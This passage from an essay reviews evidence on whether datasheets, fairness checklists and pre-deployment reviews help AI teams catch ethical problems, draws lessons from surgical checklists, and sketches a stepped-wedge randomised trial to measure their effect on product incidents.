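The evidence for datasheets, the standard documents that Gebru and colleagues proposed for datasets, is somewhat better. Karen Boyd asked in a 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, whether such tools help engineers notice ethical problems and act on them. In a 2021 study, *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd gave 23 engineers a task and a dataset with ethical problems deliberately included, and asked them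 to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

Writing a datasheet may not have the same effect as reading one that somebody else completed, as Boyd's engineers did. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes a study in which researchers asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet template. The practitioners did not connect the questions with the ethical problems the template was meant to reveal, and often struggled to judge what an outsider would need to know.

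In 2020 Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach published a fairness checklist they had designed with 48 practitioners. The practitioners thought a checklist could replace improvised procedures and support individuals who were already raising concerns. The researchers did not test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer products. They also recognised that a procedure alone cannot settle conflicts between values, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

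### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have mostly examined the quality of the assessment. The *Privy* study, the workshops on AI-assisted brainstorming and the Dutch evaluation of human rights assessments all judged what people wrote down.

*TEDI* (2025) takes the same approach to data. Its researchers wrote 143 questions about how a dataset was made, each with an answer that a second person could verify from the documentation. They applied them to more than 100 datasets that combine material such as pictures and text, and concluded that many popular ones fall short of minimum ethical standards. The method makes datasets easy to compare, but it relies on what their creators wrote down, so a dataset made with everyone's consent could score as badly as one made without it if the creator forgot to document the consent.

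None of these studies measured harm to users. A better risk assessment could lead to a safer product, but this can't be assumed. The childbirth checklist greatly improved what staff did, with no measurable effect on overall deaths.

### How a list of questions can change a decision

A checklist can help as a reminder when people know what to do, agree that they should do it and sometimes forget. Across the eight hospitals in the first surgical study, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. A software team might similarly forget to rehearse a rollback. A code of ethics is a poor reminder because it doesn't name the particular task someone has forgotten.

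A checklist can also force a conversation. Lucian Leape says in an interview published by the US health agency AHRQ (*In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD*, 2015) that in 25 years as a surgeon he never thought anyone else was responsible for preventing an operation on the wrong side of the body. A nurse who has heard the plan can speak up when the surgeon departs from it. On a product team, the engineer may know that the training photographs are all well lit and the salesperson may know that the customer's clinics are dark, but neither can see the problem until they talk. Lee and colleagues tried out their question bank in 90-minute interviews with project teams, which probably revealed more than sending them a form would have.

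When a team writes down its answers, other people can check them later, as the contradictions in New Zealand's chatbot assessment show. After an accident, the team will also find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Asking these questions before deployment matters little if the launch goes ahead whatever the answers are. A surgical team can delay the first cut if it finds that no blood is available. In Amsterdam, the official in charge could end the welfare-fraud pilot, but the Participation Council could only object.

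### How checklists fail

Box-ticking is hard to detect from the forms alone. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* examined 1,437 checklists from a Croatian hospital in 2024 and 2025. The hospital's director sent a letter saying that the checklist was mandatory, managers met department heads, and auditors reviewed the forms. Average completion rose from 78.3% to 94.7%. The forms would look the same whether surgical teams had started to talk more before operating or someone had started to fill in the blanks afterwards.

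Vague questions make it easy to bluff, because any team can truthfully say that it has considered fairness. Bluffing is harder when the team must give the false positive rate in each country and the date of the test. But an organisation that asks only for verifiable facts will favour matters that are easy to document, and may not ask whether anyone wants the product.

The timing of a checklist also matters. Surgical teams check on antibiotics before the first cut because the drugs work best if given in the hour before it. Product teams often go through their checklists at a much less useful time. If a team checks only a week before launch whether its data represent the users, and it finds a gap, it has to delay the product by months or explain the gap away.

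People may also lack the authority or the incentive to act on an honest answer. Leape contrasts medicine with aviation, where "the pilot goes down with the plane". A surgeon's mistakes mostly hurt the patient, just as a product team's mistakes mostly hurt its users. Leape thinks a mandate achieves little without money, training and committed leaders, and cites a Michigan project on infections in which staff prepared for five months before they began, longer than most companies would spend preparing to use a form.

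### A study that could measure the effect

Urbach and colleagues want researchers to test safety measures in randomised trials, including the stepped-wedge design used in Norway. In this design, every group eventually adopts the new procedure, in a random order. A large AI company could do the same with its product teams, for example by dividing 80 teams at random into four groups and having one more group start using a new pre-deployment review each quarter.

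| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The outcome would be the share of launches that cause a serious incident within, say, six months. The staggered start matters because other things change during the study. If the company buys better testing software in the third quarter, incidents may fall in all four groups. Researchers who only compared incidents before and after the new review would attribute that improvement to the review. With a staggered start, they could compare groups A and B with groups C and D in the same quarter and see that incidents had fallen equally in both pairs.

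If 10% of launches now cause a serious incident and the new review reduces this to 7%, the study would need about 1,350 launches under each procedure for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the review reduces incidents from 1% to 0.7%, the study would need about 14,700 under each. The real numbers would be higher, since launches by the same team tend to resemble each other. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in a year might be almost enough for the first case, and only a company like Meta, with tens of thousands of reviews, could attempt the second.

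Incidents would be difficult to count fairly, because a team that has just answered 50 questions about possible failures may notice and report more of them. A good review could therefore appear to make products worse. Researchers would need to look for incidents the same way in every group, for example by having outsiders examine complaints and a random sample of outputs without knowing which review each team used. Some harms would also take longer than six months to appear.

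Teams talk to each other, so a manager in group D may borrow group A's questions early. Haynes and colleagues gave this kind of problem as their reason for not assigning the checklist to operating rooms at random. Assigning whole departments would reduce it but leave fewer groups to compare. The researchers should also count every team in the group it was assigned to, even if the team ignored the new review. The Norwegian trial did not do this. They should also sit in on some of the reviews. Otherwise, if the result were disappointing, people would argue, as they did over Ontario, about whether the questions or the teams were to blame.

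A more ambitious version would give half the teams only the questions and the other half the same questions plus a reviewer who can stop the launch. This would test whether the power to stop a launch adds anything, but it would need about twice as many launches to measure each effect with the same precision.

A regional ethics committee treated the Norwegian trial as an improvement to the service, so the researchers did not need patients' consent. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* uses this trial to discuss whether such work should count as research. Users of an AI product would have a similar reason to ask why some of them got the less careful review. A company could partly justify the staggered design if it could not have trained all its teams at once anyway.

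The company would also have to agree to publish the result, even if it showed that its review made no difference. Plaintiffs, regulators and the product managers who have to fill in the forms would read it.
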